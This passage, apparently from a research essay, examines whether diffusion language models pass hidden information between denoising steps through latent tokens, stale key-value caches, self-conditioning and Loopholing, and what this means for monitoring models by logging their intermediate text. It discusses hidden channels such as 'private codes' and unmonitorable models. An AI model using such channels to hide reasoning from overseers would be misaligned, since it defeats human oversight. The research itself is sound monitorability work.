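Masked positions are also useful within a pass because the network computes vectors for them, which other positions can read through attention. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* uses the term "latent tokens" for positions that the network predicts but the sampler doesn't fill.

To measure the value of letting blank positions attend to each other, researchers trained two kinds of small model on puzzles. One was a standard masked model. In the other, each blank could attend to the filled positions and itself but not to other blanks. The standard model solved 80.2 per cent of Sudoku puzzles and the restricted one 68.1 per cent. On Zebra, a set of logic puzzles, the scores were 96.9 and 71.5 per cent. The restricted model processed about half as many tokens, because it could skip the blanks it was not about to fill.

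The researchers also trained a model in which they could choose how many blank positions the target position could read, and its Sudoku accuracy rose with that number. This makes sense because finding one digit usually requires working out what several other empty cells could contain, and the blank positions serve as working space for these intermediate results.

The sampler clears this working space after every pass. The blank positions all start the next pass from the same mask vector and differ only in location, so any partial deduction about a cell is lost unless the sampler wrote a digit that implies it. Latent tokens therefore add hidden computation within a step but don't carry information from one step to the next. They also don't increase opaque serial depth, because the model processes the blank positions in parallel through the same layers, which leaves the longest chain of operations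 unchanged.

### A deleted keyword that came back

One experiment by Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys looks at first like evidence of a stored plan. They took one successful run for each of 100 prompts that required certain words to appear. Halfway through each run, they replaced a required word already on the canvas with a different token, then let the model finish the text. The sampler never revises a committed token, so the word could not return to its old place.

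The missing word reappeared elsewhere in 96 per cent of runs that continued with classifier-free guidance and 92 per cent of runs without it. Classifier-free guidance runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. The word typically reappeared about five words from its old position. Extra copies in the original text don't explain this, because on the 68 prompts where the undisturbed text contained the word only once, it still came back in 94 per cent of guided runs and 88 per cent of unguided ones. Replacing other words in the same way never caused a required word to go missing.

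The prompt can explain the result. It named the required word, and the network received it on every pass in both versions of the experiment. When the canvas lacks the word, the prompt and canvas give the network all the information it needs to write the word in one of the remaining blanks, without any record of having written it before. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys conclude, more modestly, that the requirement is not tied to one position and that the model can meet it in several ways.

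Deleting the word from the prompt at the same moment would test how much the prompt contributes. If the word still came back, the cause would have to be the rest of the canvas, where a half-written sentence about a lead and a walk in the park, for example, makes "dog" likely. In either case the source would be visible text. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* reports a loosely comparable experiment that masked words again partway through a run on ordinary encyclopedia text. The effects were largest in the middle of the run and stayed mostly at the disturbed positions. The difference may come from the keyword prompts, which could have led the network to make up for the damage elsewhere, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

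In the same work, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys tested how early in a run guidance could be dropped. For each prompt, they rebuilt the canvas at seven points in a recorded run and generated 24 continuations with guidance and 24 without from each point. They looked for the earliest point after which guidance made little difference to whether the text met the requirement. At that point, about 70 per cent of positions were typically still masked for keyword prompts, and 78 per cent for prompts that asked for a certain length. Among the prompts that had such a point, dropping guidance there lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points at most on any task. Every continuation started from tokens, so the prompt and a mostly masked canvas were enough to preserve most of what guidance had achieved.

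### Predicting the end without a link

Amador Díaz López tested LLaDA and Dream, each in a base and an instruction-trained version, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. He generated 20 answers to every question with each version, for a total of 32,000 runs, and measured how early the tokens in each run settled. He then used one run of a question to predict whether the other runs would agree on an answer. This prediction scored 0.854, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.753 for a prediction based only on the model and the benchmark.

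No information passed between these runs. One run predicts the others because they use the same network and the same question, and the answer to an easy question tends to settle early in every run. Two steps of a single run have even more in common, since they share the prompt and most of the canvas. An early step would therefore predict the final answer well even if it passed only tokens to the later steps.

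Conditional probing can also mislead here. If the activations at step 50 contain the right answer but the sampler commits none of its tokens, adding those activations to a simple probe on the canvas at step 51 will greatly improve the probe. The gain looks like hidden information passed to step 51, but the program discarded the activations before that step began. In a standard masked model, a decoded answer is evidence about what that step computed. Showing that a later step received the answer would require swapping the carried state, and LLaDA and Dream have no carried state until someone adds one.

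## Reused caches as an unintended link between steps

Engineers who speed up LLaDA and Dream often unintentionally add state that carries over between steps. Ordinary sampling runs the whole network over the whole sequence at every step, even when it fills only one blank. Caching methods avoid much of this work by reusing results from an earlier pass.

These caches usually store keys and values. In an attention layer, every position produces a query, a key and a value, and compares its query with the other positions' keys to decide how much of each value to read. Storing a position's key and value lets other positions read from it without the network processing it again. *Fast-dLLM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised LLaDA's speed on GSM8K from 6.7 to 21.2 tokens per second with a cache alone. However, the stored keys and values were computed from an earlier version of the canvas.

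### One step with a stale cache

Suppose LLaDA is writing 256 tokens in blocks of 32, Fast-dLLM's usual setting, and has just finished the first block. The program runs one full pass over the prompt and the canvas and stores every layer's keys and values while the second block is still blank. The sampler then writes "eggs" at position 40.

On the next pass, the network processes only the 32 positions of the second block. They read fresh keys and values from each other and stored ones from everywhere else. Lee, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Polestar*, write the attention step as

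A_B(t) = Attn( Q_B(t), K_old ∪ K_B(t), V_old ∪ V_B(t) ),

where B is the active block, t is the current step, and "old" marks results from the start of the block. In a full pass, the positions in the prompt would have attended to "eggs", and their own keys and values would have changed. In the cached pass, they still have the values they had when position 40 was blank. If the sampler fills one blank per step, these values are 31 steps old by the end of the block. A new full pass then refreshes everything.

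A dual cache freezes the text on both sides of the active block. A prefix cache freezes only the prompt and the finished blocks, and the network recomputes everything from the active block onwards. *NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a progression from no cache to prefix cache to dual cache, towards more approximation and more speed.

Other methods refresh their caches on different schedules. *dLLM-Cache* (2025) mixes full refreshes, refreshes of the response alone, and partial updates of selected tokens. *Mask Tokens as Prophet* (2025) recomputes the prompt every T steps and holds it fixed in between. *EntropyCache* (Cheong, Son and colleagues, 2026) refreshes the cache whenever the sampler has just committed a token whose prediction had an entropy above 1.5, so the previous step's predictions also determine how the next step is computed.

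### What such a cache can hold

Stored keys and values are carried state by definition, but Fast-dLLM's cache adds no information to the current canvas. The cache depends only on the canvas at the start of the block, which can be rebuilt from the current one by masking the active block. Two runs with the same visible state therefore have the same cache, apart from rounding, and I(y; h | v) is zero.

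dLLM-Cache is different because it can refresh partway through the writing of a block. Its contents depend on which tokens were in place at each refresh, and the current canvas doesn't show that. If two runs fill the same blanks in different orders, they can arrive at the same canvas with different caches. A log of every canvas and every refresh would still be enough to rebuild both.

In a masked model, committed tokens never change, so an older canvas is the current one with more blanks. Stale activations therefore can't contain text that is no longer on the canvas. However, the activations at a blank position reflect the network's prediction for that position, so a cache can preserve a prediction that a fresh pass would have revised.

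Caches also don't lengthen the longest chain of hidden computation, which opaque serial depth measures, though a stale cache can still bias a model's choices. Layer 20 of the current pass reads keys and values from layer 20 of an older pass, and these depend only on the layers below. A chain that runs through the cache therefore always moves up through the layers and ends after the last one, however many steps it crosses. If a vector goes from the output of one pass to the input of the next, the chain can grow with every step.

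### The cache against recomputation

The natural test keeps the tokens fixed. Take one canvas from the middle of a run, and run the next pass twice, once with the stored results and once with everything recomputed. Tai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Quantization for Diffusion Language Models*, define the difference between the two sets of keys and values as the cache-reuse error:

E = C_reused − C_full.

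In a left-to-right model E is zero for all earlier tokens, but in LLaDA it generally isn't.

The size of E doesn't show whether it matters, so an experimenter also has to compare the outputs. They can measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each blank, check whether the sampler would write the same tokens in the same places, and then let both runs finish and compare their answers. This test replaces the cached results with the kind of input that the network saw in training, which an ablation to zero does not.

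The noise floor may not be zero, because reading from a cache and recomputing use different arithmetic even when their results should agree exactly. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares left-to-right models with and without their caches in half precision, a 16-bit number format. The generated text differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, including those in which the model always chose the most probable token. One way to measure the floor for LLaDA is to make the same comparison immediately after a refresh, when the stored results are not yet stale and any difference comes from rounding.

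### What the published comparisons measured

Most published comparisons cover only final accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested their cache separately from their other speed-ups. Tai and colleagues started from Fast-dLLM's caches in their work on compression. Cheong and colleagues reimplemented several methods in one codebase. *TraceQuery* (Jin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested dLLM-Cache and d²Cache against full recomputation. The table gives percentage scores for LLaDA-Instruct on GSM8K and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The first number in each cell is the score without a cache.

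| Source | Cache | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fast-dLLM, prefix | 79.3 → 79.5 | 41.5 → 42.7 | 29.4 → 29.6 |
| Tai and colleagues | Fast-dLLM, prefix | 78.6 → 78.5 | 42.1 → 42.1 | 29.8 → 26.6 |
| Tai and colleagues | Fast-dLLM, dual | 78.6 → 77.9 | 42.1 → 36.0 | 29.8 → 25.8 |
| Cheong and colleagues | Fast-dLLM, dual | 78.5 → 78.0 | 48.2 → 44.5 | 42.4 → 39.2 |
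| Cheong and colleagues | d²Cache | 78.5 → 78.0 | 48.2 → 41.5 | 42.4 → 40.8 |
| Jin and colleagues | d²Cache | 76.3 → 52.8 | 35.4 → 36.6 | 36.8 → 35.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | dLLM-Cache | 76.3 → 73.4 | 35.4 → 36.6 | 36.8 → 28.4 |

Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changes in most rows, while the programming scores fall more often. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a change of one point is less than two problems. In Tai and colleagues' results, the HumanEval score falls from 42.1 with the prefix cache to 36.0 with the dual cache, a difference of ten problems. This is one of the cleaner comparisons because the dual cache differs from the prefix cache only in freezing the blank text after the active block.

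Wu and colleagues describe accuracy as staying within one or two points of the original, but their results include larger drops. LLaDA fell from 57.1 to 53.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and Dream fell from 56.6 to 53.2 on MBPP. Scores can also rise. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Dream-Instruct went from 79.2 to 83.7 on GSM8K with dLLM-Cache.

The two rows for d²Cache differ by more than 20 points on the same model and benchmark. Jin and colleagues ran LLaDA-Instruct without its chat template, the formatting it learned for conversations, and processed 16 problems at a time. Either choice could partly explain the gap. A single accuracy figure for a caching method is therefore weak evidence of how much its stale state matters in general.

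Accuracy also shows only the net change. Cheong and colleagues report a drop from 78.5 to 78.0 on GSM8K, which is six problems out of 1,319, but the cache could have turned 60 right answers wrong and 54 wrong answers right. The share of problems whose answer changed would be a more useful measure of a carried state, and it takes no extra model runs to compute.

Lee and colleagues compared cached keys and values with recomputed ones step by step, using LLaDA-Instruct on GSM8K. The error was concentrated in the blocks immediately before and after the active one, mostly at positions whose attention was changing fastest. Tai and colleagues also measured attention patterns and output scores step by step, but they report how often one way of compressing the cache beat another. Neither result shows how often stale cache entries alone change the next token.

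### How fast the activations move

A cache can only be as stale as the activations are changeable. Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026), in *CAI-DLLM*, measured the change in LLaDA-Instruct's activations h between adjacent steps as

D(t) = ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖ / ‖h(t−1)‖,

averaged over positions. Across all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, D was about 2–3 per cent in the first nine layers and 6–14 per cent from layer 17 upwards. For two vectors of equal length, a 14 per cent difference is a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which fits the high similarities that Zhong and colleagues found on ten problems.

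Lee and colleagues also observed this drift in runs with no cache, so it is not itself a cache error. When the sampler wrote "May", the positions holding related words such as "April" changed more than others. The network is designed to adjust its representation of old text as new text appears, and a cache prevents part of that adjustment.

Averages also hide bursts of change in the cached values. Cheong and colleagues followed one GSM8K problem through 256 steps and compared the uncertainty of each newly committed token with the change in all the value vectors at the next step. The two had a rank correlation of 0.644, where 1 would mean identical ordering, and the pattern also held across 64 problems from each of four benchmarks. Committing an uncertain token changes the network's representations of the rest of the sequence, so a cache is least reliable just afterwards.

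### Harmless and consequential staleness

Much of the cache can be left stale without lowering accuracy. *Attention Is All You Need for KV Cache in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes Elastic-Cache, which stops updating the cache for masked positions far from where the model is writing. At one window size, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.4 per cent with this freezing and 80.6 per cent without it. *d²Cache* (2025) similarly finds that a masked position's keys and values need updating only while they are changing rapidly.

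Jin and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an error in the activations may change the sampler's choice of what to write next, which may change the rest of the run, which may in turn lead to a worse answer. Most errors don't change that first choice, so they have no further effect.

With the model, sampler and schedule fixed, one study compared the order in which a cached run and a full-recomputation run filled the blanks. The two orders diverged even where the predicted tokens agreed. Another experiment used problems that full recomputation had solved. Each run followed the first part of the full-recomputation path, then continued with the cache. Accuracy fell as that first part got shorter.

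The reference is useful because it needs no outside labels, but it records only the order of positions, not the tokens. Jin and colleagues say that it isn't the only good path and may not be a correct one. The second experiment is also biased because it starts from solved problems, so any change to a run, including random noise, can lose a right answer but can't gain one. A fair control would be to disturb the activations by the same amount in a random direction and check whether accuracy falls as far.

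TraceQuery uses a small network, the router, to choose which blanks to recompute at each step. Giving the router the main model's up-to-date confidence at every blank made it much better at predicting the uncached run's next choices. In real cached runs, however, most of the confidence values were left over from earlier steps, and a router that used them lowered accuracy by 7.8 points compared with one that ignored confidence.

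When a stale cache changes an answer, it may be acting as a memory of earlier guesses or just adding error. To tell which, an experimenter could take two dLLM-Cache runs that filled the same blanks in different orders, swap their caches and continue. If the earlier guesses matter, each run should move towards the answers the other run's cache favoured. If staleness only adds error, the answers should change in no particular direction. None of these studies reports such a swap.

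### Probing LLaDA with and without dLLM-Cache

In *Fast & Faithful*, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde tested whether caching changes how much information a model's activations carry about its answer. They ran LLaDA-8B on GSM8K for 64 steps, with and without dLLM-Cache. At every step, they averaged the last layer's activations over all positions and trained a linear probe on the average to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

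| | No cache | dLLM-Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| Probe accuracy, average over steps | 68.45% | 66.84% |
| Probe accuracy, steps 0–31 | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Probe accuracy, best step (63) | 83.5% | 76.0% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that caching largely preserves the causal link between intermediate states and answers, but they compare the probes with a chance level of 50 per cent, which is probably too low. LLaDA got most problems wrong, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would score about 60 per cent without the cache and 63 per cent with it, if the probe's test problems had the same mix of right and wrong answers. The early probes did almost no better than that in either version. At the last step the probe beat the constant guess by about 23 points without the cache and 13 points with it, so the loss from caching looks larger than the averages suggest.

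The two versions also wrote different text. The cosine similarity between their activations fell from nearly 1 at the start to about 0.85–0.90 by step 63. Part of that drop must come from the different tokens on the two canvases, so the study compares whole runs and doesn't isolate the effect of the stored vectors. A probe for correctness may also pick up on how hard the problem is, which the prompt already determines. Aggarwal and colleagues planned a causal test, in which they would alter the intermediate states and see how the answer changed, but left it for later work.

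### Finished blocks: encode again or keep the last pass

Newer models avoid most of these problems because they are trained to write block by block. Each block can attend to earlier blocks but not to later ones, so a finished block's keys and values never need to change. According to *MAGE* (2026), models such as SDAR and LLaDA 2.0 can therefore cache whole blocks exactly. The implementation must still specify which activations to store for a finished block.

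*Block Diffusion* (2025) runs the network once more on the block's final tokens and caches the result. The cache then depends only on the text, as in a left-to-right model. This adds one pass per block, so a block that takes 12 denoising steps needs 13 passes. DiffusionGemma also encodes each finished canvas this way before starting the next, as Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Block Ahead*.

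Keeping the activations from the last denoising pass takes less compute, but that pass ran before the sampler filled the last blanks, so the activations at those positions were computed from masks. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model asked for a poker hand with a two-word name may consider both "high card" and "full house", sample the two words independently and write "high house". Activations from the last pass would contain the two sensible options, while the text contains the mistake. Every later block would attend to those activations and so receive information that the log doesn't show.

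Keeping the cache from the last pass would also give the network unfamiliar input. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) trains a block model with all earlier blocks clean, which matches the input during generation if the program re-encodes finished blocks. *dKV-Cache* (2025) takes a similar precaution within a run, and one variant stores a token's features only after the token is decoded and in place. That may still be too early for some tokens. Cheong and colleagues tracked two positions after the sampler had filled them, and one settled quickly while the other kept changing for many steps.

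### Baselines that already carry state

Caches also complicate experiments on purpose-built memory. If researchers add a memory to a model that runs with a stale cache, as Xia and colleagues did for MetaState's benchmark scores, the baseline already carries state between steps. Accuracy could then rise because the added memory gives later steps information they never had, or only because it repairs damage from the cache by supplying a fresher summary of the canvas.

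To tell whether the memory does more than repair a stale cache, researchers need four runs: the plain model, the model with only the cache, the model with only the memory, and the model with both. If the memory helps about as much without the cache as with it, the gain doesn't come from repairing staleness. If it helps only when the cache is on, the gain is mainly a measure of how much the cache hurt the model.

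## Turning self-conditioning on and off in research models

Unlike a stale cache, which links denoising steps by accident, self-conditioning links them deliberately by giving the network its predictions from one pass as an extra input to the next. Several research groups have compared models with and without this input, and some of the gains are large. But a gain doesn't prove that the network used information from an earlier step, because the extra input also lets it benefit from a second pass over much the same problem.

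### How a network learns to use its own prediction

Ting Chen, Ruixiang Zhang and Geoffrey Hinton introduced self-conditioning in 2022, and most later models follow their recipe. For a random share of the training examples, the network D runs twice on the same noisy text xₜ at the same noise level t. The first pass receives zeros as its extra input and produces a prediction of the clean text:

x̂ = D(xₜ, t, 0).

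The second pass receives this prediction, and the training loss depends only on its output:

D(xₜ, t, x̂).

For the remaining examples, the network runs once, with zeros in place of the earlier prediction. It has to learn to work with zeros because the first step of generation has no earlier prediction. *DiLaDiff* (2026) uses the double pass on half of the batches. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) lists several continuous models that also use it half the time and one that uses it a quarter of the time.

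Training does not adjust the network's weights through the first pass. *Simple Self-Conditioning Adaptation for Masked Diffusion Models* (Cardei, Ta and Fioretto, 2026) explains that training could otherwise shape the first pass's output to help the second pass, rather than to predict the text faithfully. Blocking these updates also helps monitoring, because it removes one incentive to turn the vector into a private code.

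During generation, the program runs the network only once per step. The first step receives zeros, and each later step receives the prediction the previous step already computed. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a small model took 7.79 seconds to generate 64 texts in 64 steps without self-conditioning and 7.82 seconds with it.

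The extra input therefore holds a prediction made from the same noisy text that the second pass reads during training, but from the previous, noisier text during generation. No training example has an extra input with information that the current text lacks. The network may still respond to such information during generation, but it was trained only to use predictions that it could have recomputed from the current text.

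### Better samples, and a disputed gain in likelihood

Most on/off comparisons report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Test perplexity scores the model on real text that it did not train on. For generative perplexity, a separate left-to-right model, often GPT-2 Large, scores the diffusion model's own samples. Lower is better for both, although repetitive samples can also get a low generative perplexity.

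In *LangFlow*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared their continuous model of the same name with MDLM, a small masked model often used as a baseline. They trained both on LM1B, a collection of news sentences.

| Model | Generative perplexity, off → on | Test perplexity, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM (masked) | 103.9 → 94.9 | 31.0 → 32.7 |
| LangFlow (continuous) | 154.2 → 92.3 | 49.0 → 30.0 |
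| LangFlow, with the missing term | 154.2 → 92.3 | 49.0 → 45.3 |

Self-conditioning improved the masked model's samples but made it slightly worse at predicting real text. It improved the continuous model on both measures, though the size of the gain in test perplexity depends on how it is calculated. LangFlow's likelihood formula includes a term for how quickly neighbouring paths through the vector space converge or spread apart, which is estimated by nudging the current state and measuring how the next move changes. The self-conditioning input also changes with the state. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 30.0 when that input is held fixed and 45.3 when it is allowed to change.

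Yang and colleagues explain why the shortcut makes a model look better than it is. It gave their own continuous model, RePlaid, a test perplexity of 15.5 on web text, below the 17.5 of a comparable left-to-right model, which they consider implausible. For LangFlow, the shortcut gave 24.9 and the full calculation gave 33.3. The continuous model gains on both measures, but its test perplexity on LM1B improves by about 4 points rather than 19.

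The measured benefit of self-conditioning also depends on how the experimenter turns it off. RePlaid scored 22.1 with self-conditioning, and a copy trained without it scored 23.6. The original model scored 24.1 when its extra input was replaced with zeros. Zeroing the input of a model that had learned to rely on it therefore overstated the benefit, giving 2.0 points instead of 1.5.

When Yang and colleagues score real text with RePlaid, they run both passes at the same noise level, as in training. The gain in test perplexity therefore measures only the benefit of a second pass over the same input, and none of it can come from an earlier denoising step. The network receives a prediction from an earlier step only during generation.

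### PreDiff-LM and the 50 per cent test

The same limit applies to one of the largest reported effects. In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) converted GPT-2, a left-to-right model, into a masked diffusion model and then removed its components one at a time. They trained each version for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia articles, compared with 90,000 steps for the finished model.

| Measure | With self-conditioning | Without |
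|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 10% of tokens masked | 18.2 | 92.9 |
| Perplexity, 50% of tokens masked | 69.0 | 214.0 |
| Masked tokens predicted correctly, 50% masked | 28.4% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity, unconditional | 36.4 | 68.5 |

The 50 per cent test hides half the tokens of a real article and scores the network's guesses. The test has no earlier denoising step, so the increase from 69.0 to 214.0 doesn't measure information carried between steps. The printed sampling procedure doesn't pass an earlier prediction to the network either, so it is unclear whether the generated text ever depended on one.

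Yao and colleagues argue that the first prediction helps because, without it, the model can't take account of likely words in the other blanks when it fills each one. They say that the effect is largest when many tokens are masked, which is true of the increase in perplexity points but not of the ratio. Removing self-conditioning multiplied perplexity by about five at 10 per cent masking and by about three at 50 per cent. Removing the input that gives the share of masked tokens raised perplexity by almost the same amount, to 214.8 at 50 per cent masking. Both results may partly reflect how fast each version learns, because the models had so little training.

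### Adapting a finished masked model

Cardei, Ta and Fioretto added self-conditioning to MDLM, a masked model that had already been trained on 262 billion tokens of web text. They trained it for another 3.25 billion tokens, always with two passes, and gave an unmodified copy the same extra training. Their headline result is that samples generated in 1,000 denoising steps had a generative perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large, of 42.89 for the unmodified copy and 23.72 for the self-conditioned model.

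Other measures changed less. Test perplexity improved only from 23.73 to 23.10. The language model Gemma graded the samples from 0 to 100 for quality and coherence, and the average grade rose from 33.1 to 36.5. The variety of tokens within the samples hardly changed, so repetition doesn't explain the lower generative perplexity.

With a single step, when no earlier prediction exists, the two models scored 4,169 and 4,060, but with 128 steps they scored 87.6 and 44.6. The benefit therefore appears when the network has an earlier prediction to use, and it is much larger in generation than on real text. This result would be expected if the vector carried something useful from earlier steps, but also if each step built on the computation of the one before and small improvements accumulated.

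The usual recipe of training on a mixture of single and double passes was much less effective here. When half of the updates used self-conditioning, generative perplexity fell only to 37.04. Cardei and colleagues suggest that a finished model already predicts well when the self-conditioning input is all zeros, so training it further on that case leaves less training for learning to use the new input.

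### Extra computation or older information

Self-conditioning could help in two different ways, one of which is to save the network from repeating work. Suppose a model is solving a Sudoku. One pass works out that a certain cell must contain 7, but the sampler doesn't fill it in. The next pass reads the 7 from the carried vector and uses it to work out a neighbouring cell. The current grid already implies the 7, so a second pass over it would have found the 7 again without the vector.

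Suppose a model with random-token noise is writing about a poker hand. At one step, a random token on the canvas tips the network's prediction towards "full house" and away from "high card". The sampler then replaces that token with another one. The carried vector still shifts the prediction towards "full house", but the network could not recompute that shift from the current canvas.

In theory, a perfect predictor would never need the older prediction to restore a damaged text, because each noisier version is made by further damaging a less noisy one and so contains no additional information about the original. Real networks are imperfect and have limited depth, which is why extra computation helps them. During generation, there is also no original to restore. Several endings may be equally good, and a preference left over from an earlier step could decide between them without making the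 text better or worse.

### Recomputing the prediction at the current state

An experimenter can separate these effects by stopping a run at one state and giving the next pass three different extra inputs.

| Extra input | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Zeros | nothing |
| A prediction recomputed from the current state | extra computation |
| The prediction carried from the previous step | extra computation, and possibly older information |

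The difference in results between using zeros and using the recomputed prediction measures the value of extra computation. Any difference in results between using the recomputed and the carried predictions comes from the run's history. This second difference can be positive or negative, since the carried prediction comes from a noisier text and may be worse.

If the carried prediction performs better than the recomputed one, the experimenter should also repeat the recomputation several times on the same state, feeding each prediction into the next pass. This check is necessary because by step 50 the carried prediction comes from 50 passes, each starting from the previous one's result, while the recomputed prediction comes from a single pass. If repetition closes the gap, the carried vector was saving computation. If a gap remains no matter how many times the network repeats the pass, the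 vector probably holds information that the current state lacks.

Nguyen-Cong, Kieu and Thanh-Tung (2026) ran the central part of this control in *FastDiSS*. Using a continuous German-to-English translation model, they compared the carried prediction with one recomputed at the current step, at five settings from 5 to 1,000 steps. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The carried prediction gave worse translations with few steps. With the recomputed prediction, quality dropped slightly from 20 steps to 5 and otherwise stayed about the same.

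In this model, the older prediction was an imperfect substitute for a fresh one, but it took less compute. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues also observed that the carried prediction looked like the current one with roughly Gaussian noise added, which suggests that the difference between them was error rather than a message.

The test is limited evidence about hidden information. The network was trained with recomputed predictions, so it had an advantage when it received them again. BLEU measures quality, so two translations that differ because of their histories could get the same score. A German sentence also determines most of its English translation, so a hidden preference could change little. An experiment aimed at hidden information would use open-ended prompts and compare the probabilities of the next tokens as well as the quality of the final text.

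Nguyen-Cong and colleagues also tested ordinary self-conditioning in MDLM, without the recomputed version. These are generative perplexities:

| Steps | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1,144 | 244 | 144 | 113 | 55 |
| On | 1,434 | 255 | 134 | 98 | 46 |

When the sampler takes few steps, it fills many blanks at a time, so the prediction carried over from the previous step comes from a sequence with many more blanks and misleads the network. As the number of steps grows, consecutive sequences become almost the same, and the carried prediction becomes nearly as good as one computed from the current sequence. This pattern fits the idea that carried vectors mostly save computation.

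RePlaid's samples suggest that history may also have an effect when there are many steps. With self-conditioning and many steps, they had the least varied vocabulary of any model Yang and colleagues tested. Their scores on MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated and human text, also worsened between 512 and 1,024 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which each step takes in the previous prediction and becomes more confident. Recomputing the prediction from scratch at each step might avoid this buildup of confidence, but they did not test this.

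### A deterministic function of the current state?

Yang and colleagues state that self-conditioning gives the network only a deterministic function of quantities it can already access. If this held during generation, the self-conditioning vector would contain no hidden information, because anyone with the current state could calculate it.

They make the claim to show that their likelihood figures remain valid, and it is correct for that purpose. In training and scoring, x̂ is D(xₜ, t, 0), which depends only on the current noisy text and the noise level. During generation, however, the network at step t receives a prediction made from an earlier text and an even earlier prediction, and it has access to neither of those inputs.

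The failure is easy to see in a masked model. Suppose the sampler fills one blank per step and the canvas now contains "She", "bakes" and "for", with everything else blank. Those words could have arrived in six different orders. If "for" came last, the previous pass had only "She" and "bakes" as input, and if "She" came last, it had only "bakes" and "for". The two passes would generally make different predictions for the remaining blanks, so with self-conditioning on, two runs with the same canvas would give the next pass different inputs.

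As with DiffusionGemma's vectors, the claim becomes true again if the current state includes the whole history of canvases. It also comes closer to being true for a continuous model whose sampler adds no fresh noise. LangFlow's sampler follows a path that is in theory reversible, so its current vectors would determine the earlier ones. Recovering those would mean running the process backwards from the current vectors, rather than from text that a person could read.

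### Loopholing, and a model with no tokens in between

Jo, Yoon and colleagues developed Loopholing, a variant of self-conditioning that carries activations instead of predictions from one step to the next. *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each step adds a carried vector c to the embeddings of the current tokens and runs the network to get the last layer's activations h. The sampler uses h to choose the next tokens, and a normalised copy of h becomes the next c.

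Double passes make training take more compute, so a fair comparison has to compensate. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) trains its self-conditioned models for only 3/3.9, or about 77 per cent, of the usual number of steps, and Deschenaux and colleagues shorten training by the same proportion. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the masked version of Loopholing still solved 87.5 per cent, against 30.2 per cent for MDLM. The version with random-token noise solved 91.0 per cent, against 58.4 per cent for Duo, a similar model without the carried vector. Baselines on this benchmark vary, and MDLM reached 49.7 per cent when Chen and colleagues trained it, but the gain is much larger than the difference between the two MDLM results.

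Deschenaux and colleagues then built LAW, a model that passes no tokens between steps. It starts by converting random tokens to embeddings. After each step, it computes the same kind of averaged embedding that DiffusionGemma carries, and the next step receives only this average, the prompt and the noise level. LAW converts vectors back into tokens only after the last step.

LAW and its rivals were trained on 11.8 million synthetic mathematics problems and tested on GSM8K, where each model had to write a Python program that computed the answer. With 1,024 steps and ordinary sampling, LAW solved 42.2 per cent of the problems and random-token Loopholing solved 34.5 per cent. Loopholing solved 38.7 per cent when it carried the averaged embedding instead of activations, so about half of LAW's advantage came from the choice of vector, and the rest from dropping the tokens and other changes in training.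 The averaged embedding was essential to LAW, which solved fewer than 1.5 per cent of the problems when normalised activations were the only link between steps.

LAW has no tokens between its first and last steps, so the question of what passes between steps "beyond the visible tokens" has to be redefined. The visible state consists of the prompt, the step number and, at most, the random starting tokens, which are noise. If the log leaves out the starting tokens, everything the run has worked out about its answer counts as hidden. If the log includes them and the final step always picks the most probable tokens, the whole run is deterministic and the conditional mutual information is zero. Neither result shows whether a person could follow what the model is doing.

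To measure how much would be lost by translating each vector into text, an experimenter could replace every vector partway through a run with the embedding of its most probable token, let the run continue and see whether the answers get worse. A large drop in quality would mean that the blends of several tokens mattered.

One of the settings Deschenaux and colleagues tested comes close to this experiment. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 98–2 before the averaging, so most vectors end up close to the embedding of one token. LAW solved 48.8 per cent of the GSM8K problems this way, more than with the full blends. This suggests that LAW doesn't depend heavily on finely balanced mixtures, and that a log of the top token at each position might capture much of the information it carries. The evidence is indirect, because the low temperature also makes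 the final choice of tokens less random, which can raise accuracy by itself.

Retraining can add such a link to an existing model with relatively little compute. Duo passes only tokens between steps. Deschenaux and colleagues retrained a finished Duo model as LAW for 15,000 steps, using about 8 per cent of the original training compute. Its GSM8K score rose from 17.2 to 58.7 per cent, above the 53.9 per cent of a comparable left-to-right model. The retrained version has no intermediate canvases, so it can't be monitored, as Duo can, by saving the canvas after every step.

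## DiffusionGemma with its carried vector cut down to a few tokens

In June 2026, Engels and colleagues tested whether DiffusionGemma, like LAW, can work without blends of many tokens. They cut each carried vector down to a few tokens at every denoising step, and the model still solved its problems as long as they kept about eight tokens per position. How reassuring this is depends on what the remaining tokens hold and how much of the model's work the tests could detect.

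### What passes between steps

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, a left-to-right model, on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training used. The two models have the same layers, so they are natural to compare.

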